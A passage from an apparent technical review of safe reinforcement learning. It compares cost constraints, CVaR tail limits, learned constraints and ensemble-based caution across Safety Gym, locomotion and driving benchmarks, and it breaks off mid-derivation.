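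Finally, a limit on the average crash rate lets good models offset bad ones. Suppose the budget is 5%, and there is a 90% chance that the shortcut is perfectly safe and a 10% chance that it causes a crash on 40% of trips. The average crash rate is 4%, so a fleet of cars may use it. If the shortcut turns out to be dangerous, every car will crash at eight times the budgeted rate until someone changes the policy. A designer who only wants to limit the expected number of crashes can accept this, but one who has promised to keep the fleet's actual crash rate below 5% has to apply the budget to the bad models as well.

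## Does the designer have to say what is unsafe?

Every calculation about the shortcut assumed that someone had defined a crash for the car. In Safety Gym the designer writes that definition by hand as a cost function, and a robot has reason to avoid only what it covers. In the easier version of the Goal task, a fragile vase stands among the hazards, but hitting it adds nothing to the cost. The same is true of a pillar in the easier version of the Push task. Ray and colleagues left these objects out of the cost function deliberately, but a designer who had forgotten the vase would have written the same function. A robot could hit the vase in every episode and still have a total cost of zero.

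### Moving the problem or solving it

Ray and colleagues raise this objection themselves. Rewards often go wrong because designers can't put everything they want into a formula, and a cost function has the same limitation. It can leave out an unsafe behaviour or accidentally encourage a harmful one. Critics therefore say that constraints only move the *alignment problem* (making an agent behave as its user intends) from the reward function to the cost function. Mohammedalamen and colleagues add that the approach doesn't scale, because nobody can list every hazardous situation in an open-ended setting.

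Ray and colleagues reply that designers needn't write the cost function by hand, since methods that learn rewards from human data can learn costs too. They also expect that separating things to do from things not to do will make learning easier by narrowing the search. They conjecture that a cost for hitting a person can be reused across tasks, which would then apply to learned costs too. The Safety Gym experiments all used hand-written costs, so they didn't test whether learned costs can be reused.

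Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, treats constraints as part of the training objective, specified a little differently. On this view they belong with reward design, because they define what the engineer asks for more than how the agent explores, though he grants that they limit exploration to some extent. The argument fits the Lagrangian method well, since that method adds a weighted cost to the reward and doesn't change how the agent explores. If Hubinger is right, a constraint deserves no more trust than the reward. The practical question is then whether people make fewer mistakes when they specify the two separately.

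### An agent that learns when to ask for help

The strongest alternative is an agent that works out for itself when to be careful. Mohammedalamen and colleagues proposed one in 2021, and a journal published the work in October 2025. In their first task, the agent sees an image of a handwritten digit and chooses among eleven actions. Ten of them name a digit and earn 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The eleventh always earns 0.25. The researchers think of it as asking for help, although the agent only sees a numbered action. After training, they show the agent pictures of clothing or letters, for which no digit is correct.

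They train an ensemble of 2,000 networks on 60,000 digits to predict the reward of each action. A procedure called *k-of-N*, which Chen and Bowling introduced in 2012, then turns these networks into a policy:

1. Draw *N* of the networks at random.
2. Calculate the current policy's reward according to each one.
3. Average the predictions of the *k* networks that give the policy the lowest reward.
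4. Under that average, find the actions that do better than the current policy, and make them more likely in the next round.

After 100 rounds, the resulting policy is close to the one with the best CVaR at level *k*/*N*. The most cautious version, 1-of-20, therefore roughly maximises CVaR at level 0.05. This CVaR is over reward models, so the agent is averse to epistemic uncertainty about the reward.

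Suppose that, for a picture of a boot, 60% of the networks predict a reward of 1 for the answer "8", and the rest predict 0 for every digit. The average reward for "8" is 0.6, so an agent that maximises the average answers "8". The chance that twenty randomly drawn networks all predict 1 for "8" is only about 1 in 27,000. In nearly every round, the worst of the twenty predicts 0 for "8" and 0.25 for help, so the 1-of-20 policy learns to ask for help.

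The table shows how often the agents asked for help with unfamiliar images. The greedy agent picks the action with the highest reward according to a single network.

| Images | Greedy | 1-of-20, all images together | 1-of-20, one image at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | under 2% | 29% | 89% |
| Letters | under 2% | 6% | 68% |

The last two columns differ in how the procedure picks the worst network. It picks the network that is worst on average when it computes one policy for all images together, and the network that is worst for a given image when it computes a policy for that image alone. The network that is worst on average may be quite favourable for a particular boot. The last column seems more relevant because a car usually meets one strange situation at a time, but it requires running the optimisation again for every image.

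The caution hardly hurt performance on familiar digits. The 1-of-20 policy still labelled about 97% of them correctly and asked for help with fewer than 3%. Most of the letters it labelled without asking for help look like digits, such as "o" and "s".

Methods averse only to chance have no advantage in this task, because the same image and action always give the same reward. A well-trained distributional critic learns return distributions with no spread, so CVaR equals the average at every level. Nothing in its training would lead it to predict spread for an image of a boot either. Mohammedalamen and colleagues inferred this from the structure of the task and did not test such a method. They cite earlier work in which training on the CVaR of returns in one environment produced little caution when the environment changed.

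### Caution without a help button

An engineer could solve the first task with a detector for unfamiliar images and a rule to ask for help whenever the detector fires. In the second task, the agent can only name one of the ten digits, so no action is obviously safe. Answering *a* earns *a* + 1 if it is right and loses (*a* + 2)/9 if it is wrong. A blind guess loses 0.1 on average whichever digit the agent names, but a wrong "9" loses 1.22 and a wrong "0" only 0.22. On unfamiliar images, the cautious policies chose lower digits than the other policies did, although no one had specified that low digits were safer.

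In the third task, help is available only some of the time, and an extra input shows whether it is. Asking for help earns 0.05 if it is available and loses 1.22 if it isn't. On unfamiliar images, the cautious policies often asked for help when it was available but never when it wasn't, choosing low digits instead.

The last task is a small driving simulation with a two-lane road and a shoulder on each side. The car earns 1 for each space it moves forward. It loses 2 for each space it drives off the road and twice its speed for hitting an obstacle. Its top speed is 3, but it can see only two spaces ahead. Obstacles appear only on the shoulders during training, but they also appear on the road in the test. The ordinary policies kept driving at nearly full speed, as they had in training. The more cautious policies drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles, and hit them at lower speeds.

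The car's data included no obstacles on the road, so the data didn't determine the penalty for hitting one. Some networks in the ensemble extended the penalty for collisions on the shoulder to the road, and the procedure gave weight to those networks because they were the pessimistic ones. This is a good answer to the complaint that designers must list every hazardous situation, but the designer had already put a penalty for collisions into the reward. If collisions on the shoulder had carried no penalty, the agent would not have had this reason to slow down.

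### What the designer still supplies

The help action works because there is little uncertainty about its value. Mohammedalamen and colleagues explain that training usually favours small weights, so every network learns to ignore the image for this action and output the constant 0.25. The networks therefore predict the same value for help on any image, while their predictions for the digits differ. A robust policy is cautious only if the predictions vary in this way, and the researchers warn against treating robustness and caution as the same thing.

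They tested this by adding noise to the rewards and reducing the training data. With 1% of the digits, the networks didn't learn that asking for help gives a small but constant reward, and increasing the agent's aversion to bad outcomes no longer made it ask for help. With 10%, the link between aversion and asking for help was even stronger than with the full dataset. An agent with very little data may therefore fail to recognise the safe option.

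The designer also has to set the reward for asking for help. When the researchers lowered it to 0.1, the cautious agents asked less often. At 0.5 they asked almost every time they saw an unfamiliar image, but the 1-of-20 agent's accuracy on familiar digits fell to 92%. Much like the weight on a penalty, this reward determines how much correct work the designer gives up for safety.

The method also has technical limits. It keeps a separate policy entry for every state, and training the 2,000 networks takes about 50 hours on a graphics processor for each digit experiment. More seriously, it accounts only for uncertainty about rewards and assumes that the agent knows the transition probabilities. It therefore only partly covers the snowy road that motivates the work, because snow makes tyres slip, which changes the transitions.

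In a follow-up, *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025), a simulated robot watered plants in a room where it could see its rewards in only one half. With a single reward model, the robot correctly watered ordinary plants in the other half too, but it also watered the cacti there because it never saw the penalty for doing so. Another version of the task put new kinds of plant in that half. A robot with 500 reward models and a 1-of-10 policy watered one of the new kinds about a fifth as often as a robot with a single model, and it watered ordinary plants slightly more often.

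Whether doing nothing is safe depends on the plant. The reward has no penalty for leaving a plant dry, so the robot always treats doing nothing as safe, even if an unfamiliar plant is dying from lack of water. This kind of caution works only if the reward penalizes the harms that matter, including those caused by inaction.

### Low reward or labelled catastrophe

*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) compares caution about low rewards with caution about events that someone has labelled catastrophic. Its method, CARL, first trains an ensemble of models in varied simulations where accidents do no harm. It then moves the agent to an unfamiliar environment and keeps training the models there. Before each action, the agent uses the ensemble to simulate many possible outcomes of each plan.

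One version, which needs no safety labels, scores a plan by the worse half of its predicted rewards. This amounts to CVaR at 0.5. The other version uses labels that mark each state in the simulations as safe or catastrophic, and scores plan *A* as

$$R(A) - \lambda\, g(A).$$

Here *R*(*A*) is the average predicted reward, and *g*(*A*) is the share of models whose predicted chance of a catastrophe exceeds a set threshold, summed over the steps of the plan. If one model in five exceeds the threshold at the second step, two in five at the third, and none at the other steps, *g* is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. The penalty weight λ is fixed, so this version has a separate safety signal but no budget.

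In one test, a simulated two-legged runner called the half-cheetah had to adapt to a disabled front foot. Zhang and colleagues defined a catastrophe as the runner's head touching the floor. After ten attempts, the version with labels reached a reward of about 1,400 and had the fewest catastrophes of all the methods. The version averse to low reward reached about 750, while an agent that used the same kind of model without any caution reached nearly 1,200.

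The half-cheetah comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. In the training simulations, episodes continued after a catastrophe, so the agent could still earn reward after its head hit the floor. This gave the reward-averse version less reason to avoid catastrophes. The reward-averse version also ignored the better half of outcomes, while the version with labels aimed for the highest average. Some of the gap may come from that pessimism about ordinary rewards.

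A second test avoids the problem with continuing episodes. A simulated robot hand had to rotate two balls in its palm. Dropping one carried a large negative reward and ended the episode, in training as well as in testing. The hand that was averse to low reward still dropped the balls more often than the hand without any caution, at every ball size. The hand with labels dropped them less often. Even with a large penalty for drops, aversion to low reward evidently did not work as aversion to drops.

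Aversion to low reward can be an adequate substitute for labelling catastrophes. In a pole-balancing task, both versions did better than the other methods when the pole was much longer than in training. Zhang and colleagues expect aversion to low reward to work when a catastrophe reliably predicts low reward, as when a car that hits a wall never reaches its goal. But a car can also gain reward by driving over a kerb to cut a corner, and then only a label discourages this.

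The driving simulation and CARL together suggest that designers need a description of harm more than a list of dangerous situations. Mohammedalamen and colleagues' car treated a new situation as risky because its reward already included collisions. CARL's labels helped most where the reward poorly reflected the catastrophe. In the shortcut example, too, caution changed the car's choice only when it applied to the crash rate itself.

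### Learning the cost from people

If an agent needs a description of harm, it may be able to learn one from people's behaviour instead of a written specification. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes this task as using demonstrations by experts to infer the constraints they implicitly follow. The method in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) starts from a known reward and repeatedly adds the constraint that best explains what people did. For example, if people want the shortest path but all walk around one patch of floor, that patch is probably off limits.

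People who take a longer route may be avoiding something unsafe, or they may just like that route. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations. Most methods therefore assume that the reward is known and look for the smallest set of constraints that fits. Assuming a known reward is a strong assumption for human drivers, who rarely have the same route and the same preferences.

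Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, avoid it by requiring only that every demonstration is safe. They describe each policy by its average totals of certain *features*, such as seconds spent speeding. If each cost is a weighted sum of the features, any policy whose totals are a weighted average of the demonstrated ones is also safe:

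$$f(\pi) = \sum_i w_i\, f(\pi_i), \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1 .$$

Suppose one acceptable driver speeds for 10 seconds per trip and never follows too closely, while another never speeds but follows too closely for 6 seconds. A policy with 5 seconds of speeding and 3 of close following is halfway between them, so its expected costs are within every budget. A policy with 10 and 6 might exceed a budget. The method also rejects a policy with 2 and 1, because these two demonstrations alone don't show that less of both is safe. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set of policies is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions.

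Their experiments test the conjecture that a separate cost transfers between tasks. In one driving simulation, they learned constraints from cars turning left and right at a crossing, then rewarded a car for going straight. In another, they learned the constraints among very defensive drivers and applied them among very aggressive ones. The learned constraints kept the car safe in both tests. With about 200 demonstrations, the car also earned high rewards, although the program sometimes failed to find a policy in the safe set and defaulted to stopping before the crossing.

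They compared this with *inverse reinforcement learning*, which explains demonstrations by a reward alone. Cars trained this way usually avoided crashes, which also lowered the reward, but ignored speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the reward. Violations became much more frequent on the new task, probably because the learned penalty was no longer the right size. Fixed penalties chosen by a designer have the same problem.

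The result is good evidence for Ray and colleagues' conjecture, but it has an important limitation. The demonstrations came from simulated drivers, and the designers chose the features, which included indicators for crashing and for leaving the road. The program learned how much of each feature is acceptable. If the designers had left out cyclists, the method could not have learned to keep its distance from them, however many demonstrations it received.

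### When a learned cost is just a learned reward

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, question whether the separation matters. A constrained method learns a cost and also adjusts a multiplier λ. But if the program can learn a cost of any size, it could learn λ times that cost directly, so the multiplier is redundant. They prove that the problems with and without the multiplier are equivalent for a broad class of cost functions. Their simpler method also matched or beat earlier ones on standard tests. This supports Hubinger's view that a constraint is another part of the objective.

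However, the proof concerns the environment in which the program learns. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that learning a correction to the reward takes less data than learning a separate cost, but the correction doesn't guarantee safety in a new environment. The separate cost transfers more safely. According to *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this is because a learned punishment may be too small to prevent a behaviour once the other rewards change, while a constraint still rules it out. The delivery car needed twice the penalty weight when its customers paid more, but its budget stayed the same.

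A separate cost can also fail to transfer when the agent's body or machine changes. Good drivers avoid crashes and every state from which a crash is inevitable, such as being ten metres from a wall at high speed. Engineers call this set the *backward reachable tube*. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that constraint learning recovers approximately this set instead of just the crashes. The set depends on the brakes, so a constraint learned from a sports car would be too loose for a loaded lorry. The paper suggests learning from several vehicles and treating as unsafe only the states that all of them avoid.

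A learned constraint can still work despite such differences. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a constraint learned with a four-legged simulated robot also worked for the same robot with two legs disabled, and for a simple robot with a different body and reward.

### Asking which of two runs is safer

Demonstrations show where experts went but don't say how close they came to harm. Beuret (2025), who works on surgical robotics, suggests showing a surgeon two recordings and asking which is safer. This needs no unsafe recordings, which hospitals can't produce on purpose. If a model gives the recordings costs $C_A$ and $C_B$, it predicts that the surgeon will call *A* safer with probability

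$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\,C_A - C_B}} .$$

With costs of 1 and 3 the probability is 88%. Training adjusts the costs until these predictions fit the surgeon's answers.

Beuret trains an ensemble of such cost models and uses the highest cost that any of them predicts. If four models give a movement a cost of 0.1 and the fifth gives it 0.9, the planner uses 0.9. The method keeps cost separate from reward and applies its caution about epistemic uncertainty to the predicted harm instead of the reward.

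A learned cost has no natural unit, so a budget of 25 means nothing until the designer has calibrated it against behaviour known to be safe. A surgeon may also prefer one recording because it is gentler on tissue and another because it is quicker, in which case the model learns a mixture of gentleness and speed. Beuret has not yet tested the method with surgeons' real preferences.

The main weakness Beuret sees is that, if every recording is safe, the models may underestimate the cost of states that no surgeon entered. Taking the highest prediction helps only if at least one model predicts a high cost for those states. There is reason to doubt that one will, because Löhr and colleagues trained an ensemble of image classifiers on blood cells and found that its members mostly disagreed less about breast scans than about blood cells.

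## Is a limit on average cost enough when only chance is at work?

If the designer has described harm correctly and the robot works in the same kind of environment it trained in, most of the remaining uncertainty is chance, such as where the obstacles are in a given episode. The case for risk aversion should be strongest here, because a limit on average cost still allows a few episodes with very high cost.

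Published results rarely show whether this happens, since benchmark tables usually report average costs. Tetteh and Fleming point out that even *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, which limits the CVaR of cost during training, reports averages on Safety-Gymnasium. In October 2026 they measured the worst episodes directly.

### How much an average can hide

Costs are never negative, so the worst tenth of episodes can't contain more than the whole cost. For every policy, therefore,

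$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{\alpha}.$$

An average cost of 25 allows a CVaR at 0.1 of up to 250, while an average cost of 2.5 guarantees a CVaR of at most 25. A designer who cares about the worst tenth of outcomes can therefore always limit the average cost to a tenth of the CVaR she would accept.

Limiting average cost to 2.5 instead of limiting CVaR to 25 may reduce return. A robot with a cost of 20 in every episode meets the CVaR limit but breaks the average limit, and its return may be higher than that of any robot that meets both. A tail limit is useful to the extent that policies with a steady, moderate cost have much higher returns than policies with almost no cost.

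### The worst ten of 100 episodes

Tetteh and Fleming first tested five standard algorithms that limit average cost, each with a budget of 25. Three add the Lagrangian method to PPO, TRPO or soft actor-critic (SAC). The other two are CPO and FOCOPS. FOCOPS solves for the best action probabilities and then fits the network to them.

The Point robot had to do three navigation tasks. According to *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), PointGoal1 has eight hazards in a square three metres wide, and PointGoal2 has ten hazards and ten vases in a square four metres wide. In PointButton1 the robot also has to dodge moving obstacles.

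After a million training steps, Tetteh and Fleming ran each finished policy for 100 episodes of 1,000 steps, with a new layout in each episode. The tail cost in the table is the CVaR at 0.1, here the average cost of the ten worst episodes. Most rows average three training runs, but SAC-Lagrangian on PointGoal2 has only one and TRPO-Lagrangian on PointButton1 has two.

| Algorithm | Task | Return | Average cost | Tail cost |
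|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | PointGoal1 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | PointGoal1 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| FOCOPS | PointButton1 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointButton1 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

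The tail costs are between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. However, only CPO also met the average budget, so it is the only example here of a policy that is safe on average but unsafe in the tail. Its ten worst episodes accounted for almost three quarters of its total cost. In the other eight rows, the algorithm failed to keep its average cost within the budget, so those results are weak evidence about whether limiting the average is enough.

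A later test on PointPush1, where the robot pushes a box, shows more clearly that an average budget of 25 doesn't keep the tail cost below 25. SAC-Lagrangian had an average cost of 8 but a tail cost of 76. That is close to the maximum possible, ten times the average, so nearly all the cost fell in the worst tenth of episodes.

### Stronger constraints on navigation

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stronger constraint, in 38 training runs with different settings. In the first, a critic predicts the worst future violation, and the policy maximizes reward only where that prediction is low. The second, from *Saute RL*, shows the robot how much of its budget is left and replaces the reward with a penalty once the budget is gone.

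The third keeps an ordinary cost critic but adjusts the multiplier λ using the tail of the costs from the last ten training episodes. One version uses the CVaR at 0.1, which for ten episodes is the cost of the worst one. The fourth is the most fully risk-averse about cost. Its critic predicts 32 quantiles of future cost, and training penalizes the policy for the highest of them.

All four failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost grew, the return on PointGoal1 fell towards zero, but the tail cost stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, where only the last two were tried, the return was near zero at every setting and the tail cost was between 200 and 420. Each setting had only one training run, but the pattern is consistent.

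This result is strange because a robot that stood still would have done better. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) point out in *SafeDreamer* that the robot starts each episode in a safe place, so it can avoid cost by not moving. The constrained robots earned about as little reward as a stationary one and had far more cost. One likely reason is that a hazard adds cost at every step, so a robot that stops inside one keeps adding cost until the episode ends. Consistent with this, Tetteh and Fleming found that the worst navigation episodes built up cost over long stretches.

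They suggest that the hazards may lie where the robot has to go. But if standing still is safe, the robot could keep even its worst outcomes safe by earning no reward, so its failure to do even that points to a problem with training. *SafeDreamer* supports this reading. Its robot learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to simulate the consequences of its actions, while a Lagrangian method limits average cost. Huang and colleagues report nearly zero average cost on five navigation tasks with camera images. On PointGoal1 and PointPush1, the robot also earned as much reward as one trained without constraints.

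An average cost below 2.5 would guarantee a safe tail at the 0.1 level. But Huang and colleagues averaged over only ten episodes, too few to measure the worst tenth. They also trained on these tasks for two million steps, twice as long as Tetteh and Fleming.

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained for ten million. Their method uses a theorem that the amounts by which a random quantity exceeds a high threshold approximately follow one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distributions. It fits such a curve to the costs above the average, reads off a high quantile *q* of the excess, and requires

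$$J_c(\pi) + q \;\le\; d .$$

This is an average budget of *d* − *q*, so the method tightens it when the tail is long. It kept the average navigation cost within 25, with a return similar to CPO's. When Gao and colleagues replaced the fitted quantile with a constant, the cost stayed within budget but the return fell. Information about the tail therefore seems to help in choosing the average budget. They plot only average costs, so we don't know how large the remaining tail was.

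### Safe tails in locomotion

The results were very different for four simulated robots that run, walk or hop under a speed limit. Each step above the limit has a cost of 1, and the budget is again 25. Tetteh and Fleming tested their own algorithm, optimistic quantile-CVaR SAC (OQ-SAC). Three cost critics each predict 16 quantiles of future cost, and the algorithm penalizes the policy for the average of the highest four, which is CVaR at 0.25. A quarter of the training examples come from the tenth of stored steps with the highest costs.

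While collecting data, OQ-SAC also shifts each action towards high reward and low cost, using optimistic estimates from the critics. The idea comes from ORAC, an algorithm that McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. The table compares OQ-SAC with SAC-Lagrangian, which limits average cost, and with WCSAC, which models costs as Gaussian and here penalises their CVaR at 0.1.

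| Robot | OQ-SAC: return | OQ-SAC: tail cost | SAC-Lagrangian: return | SAC-Lagrangian: tail cost | WCSAC: return | WCSAC: tail cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 3,255 | 597 | 2,756 | 0 |
| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 6.1 | −683 | 4.5 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8 | 481 | 34.3 |
| Hopper | 877 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 97 | 1,016 | 180 |

OQ-SAC had a safe tail in every training run on HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper, and in four of five runs on Walker2d. In the fifth, the tail cost was 28.3, slightly over the limit. SAC-Lagrangian had a safe tail in every run on Ant and Walker2d, although it limits only the average cost. On HalfCheetah and Hopper it exceeded even the limit on average cost, with averages of 308 and 70.

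To test whether CVaR made the difference, Tetteh and Fleming changed the penalty in OQ-SAC to the average of all 16 quantiles, which is the ordinary mean. On HalfCheetah this version also had a tail cost of 0, with a return of 2,948. On Hopper it had a tail cost of 0.5 and a return of 1,246, compared with 877 for the version with CVaR. The difference on Hopper is small compared with the variation between runs, but it isn't in CVaR's favour. A version with CVaR but without the shifted actions was also safe on both robots.

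Stricter budgets for average cost also worked in some cases. With a budget of 10 on HalfCheetah, SAC-Lagrangian had a safe tail and a return of 1,693, about 40% less than OQ-SAC's. With a budget of 5 on Hopper, SAC-Lagrangian had a return of 1,000 and PPO-Lagrangian had 1,319, both higher than OQ-SAC's. On HalfCheetah, PPO-Lagrangian did not have a safe tail at any budget tested. These figures come from single runs, so they show that a stricter average budget can work but not how reliably.

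The speed limit helps explain why CVaR mattered so little. A budget of 25 lets the robot speed for at most 2.5% of an episode, which can't add much return. The best policies therefore had an average cost near zero, which left few high-cost episodes for CVaR to prevent.

OQ-SAC's success is also a problem for advocates of constraints, because the method doesn't adjust λ to meet a budget. Tetteh and Fleming set the weight by hand for each task, at 20 to 30 for locomotion and 0.06 to 0.15 for navigation. In one run on Ant with an automatically adjusted weight, the final policy had a safe tail but a return of −628. On HalfCheetah, at least, the weight didn't need to be chosen precisely, since several of the seven they tried gave a safe tail and a return near 2,900.

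OQ-SAC did not solve navigation. On four navigation tasks, its tail cost ranged from 204 to 468 and its return never exceeded 5. SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian also had unsafe tail costs on these tasks.

### Are safe, high-return episodes the key?

Tetteh and Fleming propose that an algorithm can control the tail when it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and high in return. In 200 test episodes, OQ-SAC stayed within budget every time on HalfCheetah and 99.5% of the time on Walker2d, with high returns. On PointGoal2, its safe episodes had almost no return, and on PointButton1, only 7% of all episodes were both safe and high in return.

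Part of this follows from arithmetic. If the budget is 25 and the ten worst of 100 episodes have an average cost of at most 25, then at least one of those ten is within budget, and so are the other 90. Any policy with a safe tail therefore has at least 91 safe episodes out of 100. The proposal would be more useful if designers could use the share of safe, high-return episodes early in training to predict whether further training will make the tail safe, but nobody has tested whether they can.

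A high percentage of safe episodes is also not enough. When Tetteh and Fleming changed the number of hazards in PointGoal1, the robot trained with two hazards was safe in 94% of episodes but had a tail cost of 116 and no return. With one, four and eight hazards, the return stayed near 27 while the tail cost rose from 41 to 82 and then 177. They trained once for each number of hazards and kept λ at 0.06. A heavier penalty might have made the tail safe with one hazard.

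They acknowledge that the type of task confounds the comparison, because each locomotion task had at least one method that controlled the tail and no navigation task did. A running robot controls its speed at every step, while a navigating robot meets a new layout in every episode. The simulator is deterministic, as Lee and colleagues note, so chance enters mainly through the layout. The robot can sense nearby obstacles, so a more skilful one could avoid much of what looks like bad luck. The tail costs in navigation therefore probably reflect poor control more than unavoidable chance.

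### CVaR over steps instead of episodes

Lee and colleagues' work on optimized certainty equivalents, a family of risk measures that includes CVaR, provides the main theoretical argument that tail limits need not make the optimisation less exact. They search for a threshold *t* that separates the tail from the rest, and prove that the duality gap is still zero if some policy is strictly within every limit for a range of thresholds around the best one. The range is unknown in practice, so they start from a reasonable guess, and outside the range the solution is only approximate.

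In their navigation experiments, the Point robot incurred no cost on four tasks. Its return was lower than with unconstrained PPO on Button (2.6 versus 24.3), Circle (39.2 versus 60.2) and Goal (13.6 versus 21.9), but higher on Push (2.4 versus 0.9). However, the robot started every episode in the same state, so it may have learned a single safe route. Each score is an average over ten episodes of 500 steps, half the usual length.

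These experiments also can't show that a CVaR limit is better than a limit on average cost. Lee and colleagues apply CVaR at 0.3 to single steps, pooled over time, and each step has a cost of 1 if it is unsafe and 0 otherwise. If a share *p* of steps is unsafe, and *p* is below 0.3, the CVaR is *p*/0.3. This is the average cost divided by 0.3, so a limit on CVaR is equivalent to a limit on average cost. They also set the limit to zero, which forbids any unsafe step under either measure.

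The measure is more informative in their locomotion tasks, where they limit the CVaR of speed itself. The threshold *t* settled, as it should, at the speed that the robot exceeded on 30% of steps. The only comparison was again with unconstrained PPO.

### Unsafe steps in a row

Neither the average nor CVaR reflects how unsafe steps are spread within an episode. A robot that clips the edge of a hazard 25 times has the same cost as one that sits inside it for 25 steps. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, argue that sitting inside the hazard is usually worse, and propose a measure based on consecutive unsafe steps. For each episode, it divides the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps by the episode's length. It then averages the highest value from each batch of training episodes. A stricter version averages only the worst tenth of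 batches.

The stricter measure can reverse the ranking of two algorithms. On PointCircle1, where the robot earns reward for circling inside a safe zone, TRPO-Lagrangian was unsafe on 17% of training steps and SAC-Lagrangian on 33%. But in the last third of training, that measure was 0.58 for TRPO-Lagrangian and only 0.21 for SAC-Lagrangian, whose violations were more frequent but shorter.

The measure can also make a bad policy look good. In a simple task that Eckel and colleagues designed, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to drive straight through the forbidden area. The crossing took 9 of 50 steps, so the measure was only 0.18, the lowest of any algorithm, even though the cost limit was 5. They therefore recommend reading the measure together with the average cost. They used it only during training, but it would apply equally well to finished policies.

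The finished policies were compared by their CVaR of cost at 0.5, which is the average cost over the worse half of episodes. On PointCircle1, CPO, which limits average cost, had a CVaR of 24.5 and a return of 35.5, while WCSAC, which is designed to limit tail cost, had a CVaR of 139.6 and a return of 1.3. On Hopper, WCSAC again exceeded the limit, while TRPO-Lagrangian stayed within it and had nearly twice the return. These tests used only ten episodes per run, but they agree with Tetteh and Fleming's result that an algorithm designed to limit tail cost doesn't necessarily have a lower tail cost.

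### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

So far, tail-aware methods have no consistent advantage over average limits. OQ-SAC is the best example of combining a safe tail with a high return, but it did as well or better when it used the mean instead of CVaR. A fair test would compare returns at the same tail cost, with the average limit set to whatever budget produces that tail cost. In *Saute RL*, for example, a CVaR limit greatly reduced the average cost, but a stricter average budget might have done the same.

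Both methods would also need equal tuning. Tetteh and Fleming chose OQ-SAC's penalty weight separately for each task but gave WCSAC a weight of 5 on every robot, which may explain some of WCSAC's poor results.

Costs are comparable only if the task is the same too, and papers often change it. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* makes each simulated time step in navigation 2.5 times as long as in the original. McCarthy and colleagues used episodes of 400 steps and a budget of 10, and *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* ends an episode at the first violation. Since cost counts unsafe steps, a cost of 25 means something different in each of these setups.

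Papers also have to measure the same cost for their results to be comparable. Critics usually predict discounted cost, in which a violation 300 steps ahead counts about 5% as much as an immediate one at γ = 0.99. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) uses discounted cost only inside the critic and limits the CVaR of the undiscounted total, which is closer to what a safety engineer wants to know.

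Rare accidents take many more test episodes to detect. Suppose a policy gets stuck in a hazard in one episode out of 200, at a cost of 1,000, and has no cost in the rest. Its CVaR at 0.1 is 50, twice the budget, but a test of 100 episodes has a 61% chance of containing no accident, in which case the measured tail cost is zero.

Finally, the tasks should include some where a steady, moderate cost earns a lot of reward. For example, a delivery robot that brushes against hedges on every trip might be much faster than one that never touches them, with no risk of a serious collision. A tail limit would allow this but a strict limit on average cost would not, so the difference in return would measure the benefit of using the tail limit.

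## Which approach prevents accidents while the agent is still learning?

Epistemic uncertainty should matter most during training, when a robot keeps reaching states for which it has little data. Stachowicz and Levine designed their algorithm, RACER, for this situation. Their car has to cross rough ground as fast as it can. The fastest policy always keeps the car close to rolling over, so staying far from danger would make it slow.

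### How RACER responds to disagreement

RACER trains several categorical critics separately, and each predicts a distribution of future returns. To score an action, it pools these distributions and calculates the CVaR at 0.1 (the paper's plots label this level 0.9). Suppose five critics predict the return from a fast turn. Four predict 10 with certainty, and the fifth predicts 0 or 10 with equal probability. The pooled distribution then has a 10% probability of 0. Its average is still 9, but its CVaR is 0, so one pessimistic critic is enough to make the car avoid the turn. Stachowicz and Levine show a simulated rollover in which only one critic had predicted the failure, and the CVaR dropped sharply while the average stayed high.

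Averaging the five critics' separate CVaRs would give 8, a much weaker warning. The pooled CVaR can never be higher than that average. Using the threshold formula for CVaR, write $f_i(b) = b - \frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\, b - Z_i)]$ for critic *i*, whose predicted return is $Z_i$. For *N* critics and the pooled return $\hat Z$,

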